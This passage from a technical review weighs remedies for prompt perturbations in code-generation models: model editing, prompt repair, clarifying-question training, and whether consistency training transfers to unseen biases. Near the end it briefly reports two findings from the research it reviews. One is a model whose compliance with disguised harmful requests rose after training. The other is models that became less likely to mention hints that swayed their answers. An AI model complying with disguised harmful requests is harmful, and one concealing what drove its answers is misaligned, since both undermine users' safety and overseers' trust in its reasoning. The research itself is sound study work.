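It then makes up to 20 updates to a single matrix in that layer, the output matrix of its feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. With $h_{\text{pert}}$ and $h_{\text{clean}}$ as the layer's hidden states for the two prompts during editing, and $h^0_{\text{clean}}$ as the state for the clean prompt before editing, the loss is

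$$L=\text{MSE}(h_{\text{pert}},h^0_{\text{clean}})+0.1\cdot\text{MSE}(h_{\text{clean}},h^0_{\text{clean}})$$

MSE is the mean squared error, here the average squared distance between matching vectors. The first term moves the perturbed prompt's representation towards the clean one, and the second discourages changes to the clean one. CREME needs no reference program, whereas the two competing editing methods, ROME and DINM, need a correct answer. Researchers designed ROME to change facts in a model and DINM to reduce toxic output.

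The restoration score may not reliably show where the fault arises. Replacing every hidden state at an early layer gives all the later layers almost the same input as the clean prompt would, so early layers should score highly wherever the fault arises. Many layers may therefore tie, in which case the second rule determines the choice. That rule tends to select late layers if hidden states grow larger in later layers, as they often do. This may partly explain why layers 28 and 30 made up more than 40% of the choices for CodeLlama, a result the researchers interpret as evidence of specialised regions.

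The choice of layer still helps somewhat. Editing the layer CREME selected recovered 37% of the lost pass rate for the average prompt, compared with 30% for a randomly chosen middle layer, so most of the benefit evidently does not depend on finding a particular layer.

### Results on other prompts and clean prompts

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested CREME in the same eight settings as their baseline that trains added weights (LoRA), again editing with one pair of prompts and testing on others, with each pair used in turn. They give no separate score for the prompt used in the edit, where the method should do best. These are the averages, compared with 68.7% on clean prompts:

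| Method | Pass@1 on perturbed prompts | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | – |
| Self-denoising | 17.6% | −13% |
| DINM | 26.7% | 7% |
| ROME | 29.5% | 13% |
| Training added weights (LoRA) | 33.9% | 23% |
| CREME | 37.3% | 31% |

The paper's headline 63% improvement in pass@1 is relative to the low starting scores. CREME recovered less than a third of the loss, and part of that recovery may be due to chance, as with LoRA. Its lead over LoRA is also uneven. For CodeLlama, the two methods differ by about one point or less. More than half of the average lead comes from one setting, Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval prompts with missing prepositions, where CREME scored 35.4% and LoRA 19.8%.

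In a wider test with 20 perturbations, recovery averaged about 30%. It was lowest for rephrased sentences, at 16%. Both models also recovered more on MBPP than on HumanEval, perhaps because MBPP's short descriptions are more alike, so a correction learned from one also works on others.

The edits hardly changed performance on the original prompts. The researchers sampled 40 edits for each combination of model and benchmark, and average pass@1 changed by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. But each edited model contained only one edit. An assistant would need to handle many kinds of noise, and the paper does not test whether several edits can coexist in one model.

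### What each remedy needs and costs

The remedies differ in how much a developer must know about the perturbation before users start sending prompts. The last row of this table describes the large fine-tuning experiment by Liu, Foundjem and colleagues.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Preparation | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR-Defense | Nothing about the bad name, but a sound description | A name generator | Generate one name |
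| Description repair | The general type of error, for the instruction | None | Rewrite the description |
| CREME | One clean and perturbed pair for each kind, with tests | About 150 trial programs and up to 20 updates for each kind | None |
| Augmented fine-tuning | A way to produce each kind of perturbation | About 3,800 updates on 30,000 tasks | None |

The figure of 150 trial programs assumes five copies of the perturbed prompt and about 30 layers. CREME's updates are also much smaller than those in fine-tuning, since each uses one pair of prompts instead of 16 tasks and changes one matrix. A developer could therefore fix a newly discovered kind of noise quickly. Prompt repair needs even less preparation, but it adds a model call to every request, even those with nothing wrong. In a busy assistant, these calls could eventually cost more than retraining.

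Editing needs few resources, but this is a weaker argument for it if the model needs ordinary fine-tuning anyway. The CREME paper has no clean fine-tuning control, so such fine-tuning might have removed part of the performance loss that CREME recovered for CodeLlama, which had no instruction tuning.

### When the prompt leaves something out

All of these remedies assume that the prompt still determines the answer. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, give a definition that shows where this assumption fails. Let H be the set of programs that meet every stated requirement, and H\* the set that does what the user wants. A problem is ambiguous if

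$$H^*\subsetneq H$$

so that some program meets every stated requirement and is still wrong. Their example is a function `incr_list` that must return a list "with elements incremented by a number". The prompt does not give the number. If a worked example turned [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4], the number would be recoverable, and a model that failed would be showing description bias. Without the example, the number is missing, and a repair model can only guess it. Editing the weights would not help either. An edit based on a clean prompt that specified 1 could teach the model to add 1 for a user who wanted 2.

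In a master's thesis, *Prompt robustness in code generation*, Yu (2026) tested whether an agent could repair prompts with missing context. The agent restored the context and added hints about useful software libraries, and CodeT5+ then attempted 200 MBPP tasks. Pass@1 rose from 25.5–26.0% to 27.0%, a gain of two or three tasks. With five or ten attempts, the repaired prompts scored slightly higher than the clean ones, so the agent must have done more than restore what was missing. The library hints probably account for some of the gain.

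### Training a model to ask

If the information is missing, the model should ask a clarifying question. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B to do this. They took problems from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, and used Google's Gemini to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory and to write suitable questions for each. This produced 29,896 training examples.

The test used altered HumanEval problems. In one, the description breaks off after "returns True if there are two distinct elements in the list that". The original DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checks for repeated elements. After fine-tuning, the model replied that the description seemed incomplete and asked for details. When a model asked a question, it received an answer and then wrote its program. For the second fine-tuned version below, training calculated the loss only on the clarifying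 question, rather than on both the question and the problem text.

| Model | Asked a question | Asked a good question | Pass@1 after clarification | Pass@1 on clean HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek-Coder | 24.1% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.4% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned, loss on the question only | 63.6% | 51.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o mini judged the questions. The paper defines the third column as a percentage of the questions, but its values closely follow the second column for every model, so it must be a percentage of all responses. The models produced questions far more often after fine-tuning, but on this reading the share that were good fell from 88% to about 82%.

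Both versions asked more questions, but their Pass@1 after clarification fell by 7 points in one and 13 in the other. This may be because their training data contained only unclear problems paired with questions, so they had no examples of using an answer to write a program. Mixing in ordinary coding problems lowered the question rate, to 43% when unclear problems made up a fifth of the data.

The original model's score is also suspiciously high on contradictory problems, where it asked a question 2% of the time and still solved 67%. No program can meet contradictory requirements, so the model was probably relying on the part of the prompt that had not changed, or on a memorised solution. The second fine-tuned version asked a question on 49% of these problems and solved 36%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect lucky guesses that the fine-tuned model no longer made. The drop is still a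 real weakness, because a model that asks a question and receives the right answer should not need to guess.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the model asks needless questions, but the clean HumanEval scores offer indirect evidence. A question in place of a program fails the tests, so frequent needless questions should have lowered the scores, but the scores hardly changed. This is reassuring only if the model could also ask questions on clean prompts, which the paper does not make clear.

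A stricter test would use prompts like those of Mouselinos and colleagues, in which a word is missing but can be inferred from the rest of the prompt. The model should write the program for these without asking a question. Wu and colleagues' training data does little to teach the model to tell such prompts from unclear ones, because Gemini was told to make each problem unclear and was never told to remove details that a reader could recover.

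Other systems first check whether they need to ask the user a question. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each coding prompt as clear or under-specified, and a fine-tuned model that writes a question only for the under-specified ones. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), which uses no fine-tuning, runs generated programs on the same test inputs and treats differing outputs as a sign that the requirements are ambiguous. This check would miss a strong bias, because if a misleading function name makes the model write the same wrong program every time, the outputs agree and the system never asks the user a question.

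## Whether the gains carry over to unseen perturbations

Developers can't list every typo, synonym and odd function name that users will write, so a remedy is most useful if it also works on perturbations that were absent from training. Perturbations can be "unseen" in several senses, and most experiments test only the mildest one.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct tests of transfer in code generation. Its three levels of perturbation (characters, words and sentences) help to rank the tests by novelty.

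| What is new in the test | Example | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problems | Rename functions in MBPP for training and in HumanEval for testing | Mouselinos and colleagues did this; CodeFort, ProCURE and CREME also kept the kinds of perturbation the same |
| A perturbation of the same level | Train on typos, test on random capitals | Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of character noise; Face/Off went from placeholder names to misleading ones |
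| Another level | Train on synonyms, test on typos | Liu and colleagues compared all three levels; noisy test-time reinforcement learning went from paraphrases to typos, but on the same problems |
| Another part of the prompt | Train on typos in descriptions, test on renamed functions | None known |
| Natural variation | Train on generated noise, test on requests from real users | None known |

A good result on a test further down the table is stronger evidence that the gains carry over, because training did less to prepare the model for that test. Such a test isn't always harder, though, since a model trained on typos may handle synonyms better than random capitals.

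Clean fine-tuning, which uses unaltered instructions, raised StarCoderBase-1B's score on prompts with mixed perturbations from 3.0% to 17.9%. The model had not seen any of these perturbations in training, apart from any typos already in the data. A model trained on perturbed data must therefore score above 17.9% before any of its gain can be attributed to transfer.

### From one level to another

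Liu and colleagues published their full transfer results for StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest of their models. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval and, in brackets, the relative drop from the same model's clean score.

| Test prompts | Clean fine-tuning | Character-level training | Word-level training | Sentence-level training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
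| Character-level | 14.3% (32.9%) | 15.6% (12.9%) | 14.5% (15.2%) | 15.2% (26.6%) | 16.6% (17.8%) |
| Word-level | 18.4% (13.6%) | 15.2% (15.1%) | 16.5% (3.5%) | 17.6% (15.0%) | 18.5% (8.4%) |
| Sentence-level | 18.9% (11.3%) | 16.6% (7.3%) | 16.8% (1.8%) | 20.0% (3.4%) | 19.2% (5.0%) |
| Mixed | 17.9% (16.0%) | 14.5% (19.0%) | 15.0% (12.3%) | 17.5% (15.5%) | 17.7% (12.4%) |

Word-level training barely raised pass@1 on prompts with character noise, from 14.3% to 14.5%, or about a third of one problem out of 161. The relative drop shrank from 32.9% to 15.2%, almost as far as with training on character noise, but this was because the clean score fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, a loss of nearly seven problems. Measured from the original clean score, the drop would have been 31.9%.

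The same pattern holds across the table. In six cells, a model trained on one level of noise is tested on prompts with another. Compared with clean fine-tuning, the relative drop was smaller in four of the six cells, and 5.8 points smaller on average. Pass@1 was higher in only two, and 1.2 points lower on average. A user with noisy prompts would have done slightly better with the clean fine-tuned model than with one trained on a different level of noise.

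Training on the matching level did not always help either. It raised scores by 1.3 points for character noise and 1.1 for sentence changes, but lowered them by 1.9 for word changes.

The mixed model scored 16.6% on character noise, 2.3 points above clean fine-tuning and a point above character-level training. It had trained on all nine perturbations, so this is not transfer to an unseen kind, but it suggests that training on varied perturbations can help more than extra training on one level. On the other three perturbed tests, the mixed model scored within 0.3 points of clean fine-tuning.

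All of these differences could be noise. A score of about 16% on 161 problems has a standard error of roughly 2.9 points, and the difference between two such scores is usually even less certain. On perturbed prompts, no model differed from the clean fine-tuned one by more than 3.4 points. The model with character-level training scored between 15.2% and 16.6% on the three separate levels but only 14.5% on the mixture of them, which also points to chance. Mixed prompts don't seem to be harder in general, because the clean fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on them than its average over the three levels.

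In a further test, Liu and colleagues trained each of the six base models on a single level of perturbation and tested it on mixed perturbations, many from the other two levels. None of the three kinds of training gave a significantly smaller relative drop than clean fine-tuning. Word-level training came closest (p = 0.09), and the researchers suggest that it has a useful regularising effect on mixed noise. However, StarCoderBase-1B's pass@1 on this test was 2.9 points lower after word-level training than after clean fine-tuning.

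### From one kind of character noise to another

The second transfer experiment uses only character-level perturbations, where transfer should be easier. Liu and colleagues trained one version of StarCoderBase-1B on typos, one on swapped letters and one on random capitals, then tested each version on all three.

| Test prompts | Clean fine-tuning | Trained on typos | Trained on swapped letters | Trained on random capitals |
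|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Typos | 17.5% (17.8%) | 16.8% (9.2%) | 15.4% (17.2%) | 17.3% (11.7%) |
| Swapped letters | 18.7% (12.2%) | 17.9% (3.2%) | 16.8% (9.7%) | 18.1% (7.7%) |
| Random capitals | 14.8% (30.5%) | 16.0% (13.5%) | 16.3% (12.4%) | 16.3% (16.8%) |

The relative drop shrank in all six tests on an unseen kind of noise, by 9.2 points on average, but pass@1 fell in four of the six and was 0.2 points lower on average. Training on typos didn't improve the model's score on typos either, which was 16.8%, compared with 17.5% after clean fine-tuning.

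Random capitals are the exception. All three kinds of training raised the score on them by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and training on swapped letters helped as much as training on capitals. If the two extra problems solved after training on swapped letters are not luck, the gains from that training carried over to an unseen perturbation. The clean fine-tuned model also lost most on capitals, so there was more to recover.

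Liu and colleagues argue that training on random capitals generalises best because it disrupts the surface of the text without damaging its meaning, which pushes the model to rely less on memorised tokens. The model trained this way had the highest or joint-highest score of the three on every test. But it also had the highest clean score, and it did slightly worse than clean fine-tuning on typos and swapped letters. Training on noise may just have harmed this model less than the other two.

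### Why CodeFort cannot settle the question

Zhang and colleagues trained CodeFort's models on ReCode's perturbations and tested them on the same kinds of perturbation. The test used new problems and different random choices, such as new typos. CodeFort's gains over clean fine-tuning therefore belong in the first row of the scale.

CodeFort reports that function-name perturbations were much rarer in its training data than the others, which makes them the closest it has to a held-out class. The models learned mainly from altered descriptions, code and layout. If robustness transferred freely between parts of the prompt, the score under changed function names should have risen too, but it hardly rose compared with clean fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against broad transfer, since the training data included some altered names and the classes differ in difficulty. A proper test would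 leave out one class at a time, which would take four more training runs per model.

Noisy test-time reinforcement learning and Face/Off each showed partial transfer to unseen perturbations, but nobody seems to have trained a code generation model on changes to one part of the prompt and tested it on changes to another. Liu and colleagues altered only task descriptions, because their training data had no function names to alter. Their 198 fine-tuned models could be tested on HumanEval prompts with renamed functions or missing examples without further training. They report notably worse performance in preliminary tests on Java and C++, which made up about 15% and 2% of their training tasks.

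Tests on natural variation would need real requests, ideally several people's descriptions of the same task. These descriptions differ in wording, order and detail all at once, and some omit information that appears nowhere else in the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations may not represent all the variation found in practice.

### Consistency training on held-out biases

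Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly outside code, in work on models that are too easily swayed by hints in a question. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of hint, which they call a bias, and tested it on eight others.

The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, reasoning step by step in half of the examples. The researchers then add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Finally, they fine-tune the model to give its original response to the altered question. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the training targets are the model's own responses. The researchers choose the suggested answer at random, so it is sometimes right and the model can't succeed just by rejecting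 the suggestion.

The main measure is the biased reasoning rate, which compares how often the model gives a particular wrong answer with and without a hint towards it:

$$\text{BRR}=P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{same wrong answer}\mid\text{no hint})$$

As a control, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own answers to questions without hints, which serves the same purpose as clean fine-tuning in the code experiments. The test questions came from datasets not used in training, and the scores are averages over eight training runs.

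| Bias | What pushes the model towards an answer | Before | Self-training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests it | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Post hoc | The model's side of the chat already contains it | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong few-shot | An earlier example labels it as correct | 36% | 28% | 10% |
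| Wrong argument | The prompt contains an argument for it | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black squares | A square marks it, as in the earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Hindsight | A bet's outcome misleads about its value | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Distractor fact | The prompt contains an irrelevant fact about it | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Position | The order of the options changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43% | 38% | 27% |

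Consistency training cut the trained bias by 86% and the held-out biases by 37% on average. Self-training alone cut the held-out biases by 12%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the hints in the training data. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than any from the code experiments.

The gains carried over strongly to wrong few-shot examples, weakly to wrong arguments, and not at all to the position of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that position bias is difficult to reduce because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to ignore.

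The variety of the training data mattered here too. The data contained 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, a negated version, and suggestions at different places in the prompt. When the researchers used a single wording, the held-out biases fell by only 20%. *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports a similar pattern for tasks in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. The researchers trained on five or ten prompt formats and tested on five others. Training on more formats generally improved accuracy and agreement on unseen formats, although results on one of the four datasets were slightly worse with ten.

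The result most relevant to code is negative. Chua and colleagues found that consistency training taught a model to resist several kinds of misleading hint but did not make its answers steadier when questions were reworded. They wrote ten paraphrases of each test question and measured how much the model's answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when every paraphrase gets the same answer. The original model scored 1.01 bits, and it scored 1.10 after either consistency training or self-training. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

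### Later results and transfer that backfires

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The method made the models less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion, but the test used the same kind of suggestion as in training, with new questions, so it provides little evidence about unseen biases.

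A replication gave mixed results. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two open models on wrong arguments and tested them on five held-out biases. The original method reduced these biases for Llama 3.1 8B but made no significant difference on average for GPT OSS 20B, mainly because the post hoc bias got worse. Both models also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed their answer, including on the held-out biases.

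Imran and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't ask the model to repeat its earlier response. The model answers each question many times with the hint and many times without it. If $p_{\text{hint}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the shares of answers that match the hint in each case, and $T_i$ is 1 if answer i matches it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r_i=-(p_{\text{hint}}-p_{\text{clean}})(T_i-p_{\text{hint}})$$

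With shares of 40% and 5%, an answer that matches the hint gets a reward of −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. When the two shares are equal, the reward is zero. This version reduced the trained bias less than the original method did, but it reduced the held-out biases on average for both models.

Transfer can also do harm. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B against one type of failure and tested it on others. Training it to stay calm after repeated rejections by a user worked, but its compliance with harmful requests disguised by a misleading prompt rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is wrong when it should refuse. They conclude that training transfers when two situations need the same correction, but does harm when they need opposite ones.

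Their positive example is harder to interpret. Training against disguised harmful requests cut the model's bias towards users' wrong suggestions by 58%, but afterwards the model still complied with 51% of the disguised requests, slightly more than before. If it had learned a general resistance to misleading context, it should first have become better at refusing the kind of request it was trained against.

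Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general form of the training objective that helps to explain such results:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f(x,\tau_1),f(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the input x, f is whatever should stay the same, such as the answer or the model's internal state, and d measures the difference. The formula doesn't specify which differences between prompts are irrelevant. The developer decides that by choosing the versions, and the model may learn to ignore a different set of differences. The 2026 paper *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* states this concern in its title, which says that a model can learn to follow hints less without learning which ones it should follow.

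### What may differ for code

Most of the biases in these experiments add misleading text to a complete question, so a model can recover the original by ignoring the addition. In code generation, the closest equivalents are misleading function names and dead code. Description and example bias instead involve damaging or removing useful information. A model can't recover a missing keyword by ignoring part of the prompt, so it has to make better use of the rest. The gains did not transfer to paraphrased questions, which suggests that learning to ignore hints does not teach a model to use the remaining information better.

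Hints in code are also usually right, so ignoring them can make a model less accurate. Even in Chua and colleagues' own setting, ignoring hints reduced accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake. A coding assistant that learned to disregard function names would lose much more accuracy. Chua and colleagues included random suggestions in their training data, and a similar method might help here. Training prompts could pair the same descriptions with accurate, meaningless and misleading function names, so that the name is sometimes useful but never enough to determine the answer.

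The model's response to the clean prompt is not always a suitable training target for code, because renaming a variable in the prompt changes the correct completion. Rewards based on unit tests avoid this problem.

### Three explanations of transfer

When training on one perturbation helps with another, the model may have learned invariance, meaning that it treats differently presented prompts as the same task. The perturbations may also have acted as regularisation, adding noise that stops the model from fitting the exact wording of its training examples. Or the perturbations may have contributed nothing, and the fine-tuning may have helped by making the model more reliable at writing one complete function in the right layout.

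If the gains come from invariance, a model trained on one perturbation should score higher on a different one than a model fine-tuned on clean data, with no drop in its clean score. It should also still respond to changes in the requirements. The held-out biases in Chua and colleagues' experiment provide the best evidence of this kind, although the invariance they found did not extend to paraphrases. The cross-level results for StarCoderBase-1B show no advantage over clean fine-tuning.

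If the noise works as regularisation, the kind of noise should matter little. This fits the finding that typos, swapped letters and random capitals all helped about equally. It also fits the large benefit for CodeLlama-7B, which had the heaviest training and probably the most overfitting to correct. But a less overfitted model should also do at least as well on new clean problems, and every kind of noise lowered StarCoderBase-1B's clean score. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would be a useful comparison, because if it worked as well as typos, there would be no need to imitate users' mistakes.

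If the task format is the main cause, clean fine-tuning should provide most of the gain, and models that already follow instructions well should gain little. The first prediction closely matches Liu and colleagues' main results. Outside code, Irpan and colleagues noticed that consistency training sometimes raised accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and suggest that it may have prepared the model for that format. But format can't explain everything. In CodeFort, clean fine-tuning made models more robust to changed descriptions, function names and layout, but they still had almost no robustness to dead code until they were trained on it.

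One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would take a model that already follows instructions and give it equal amounts of clean fine-tuning, clean fine-tuning with dropout, or fine-tuning on descriptions with typos. They would then test each version on renamed functions, missing keywords and descriptions in which one requirement had changed. If the typo-trained model did better on the first two tests and no worse on the third, that would favour invariance. If the dropout model did equally well, regularisation would be the simpler explanation. If all three versions scored the same, well above the original model, that would point to the task format or extra practice. If the typo-trained model did better on renamed functions but missed the changed requirements, it would have learned to rely less on the prompt.
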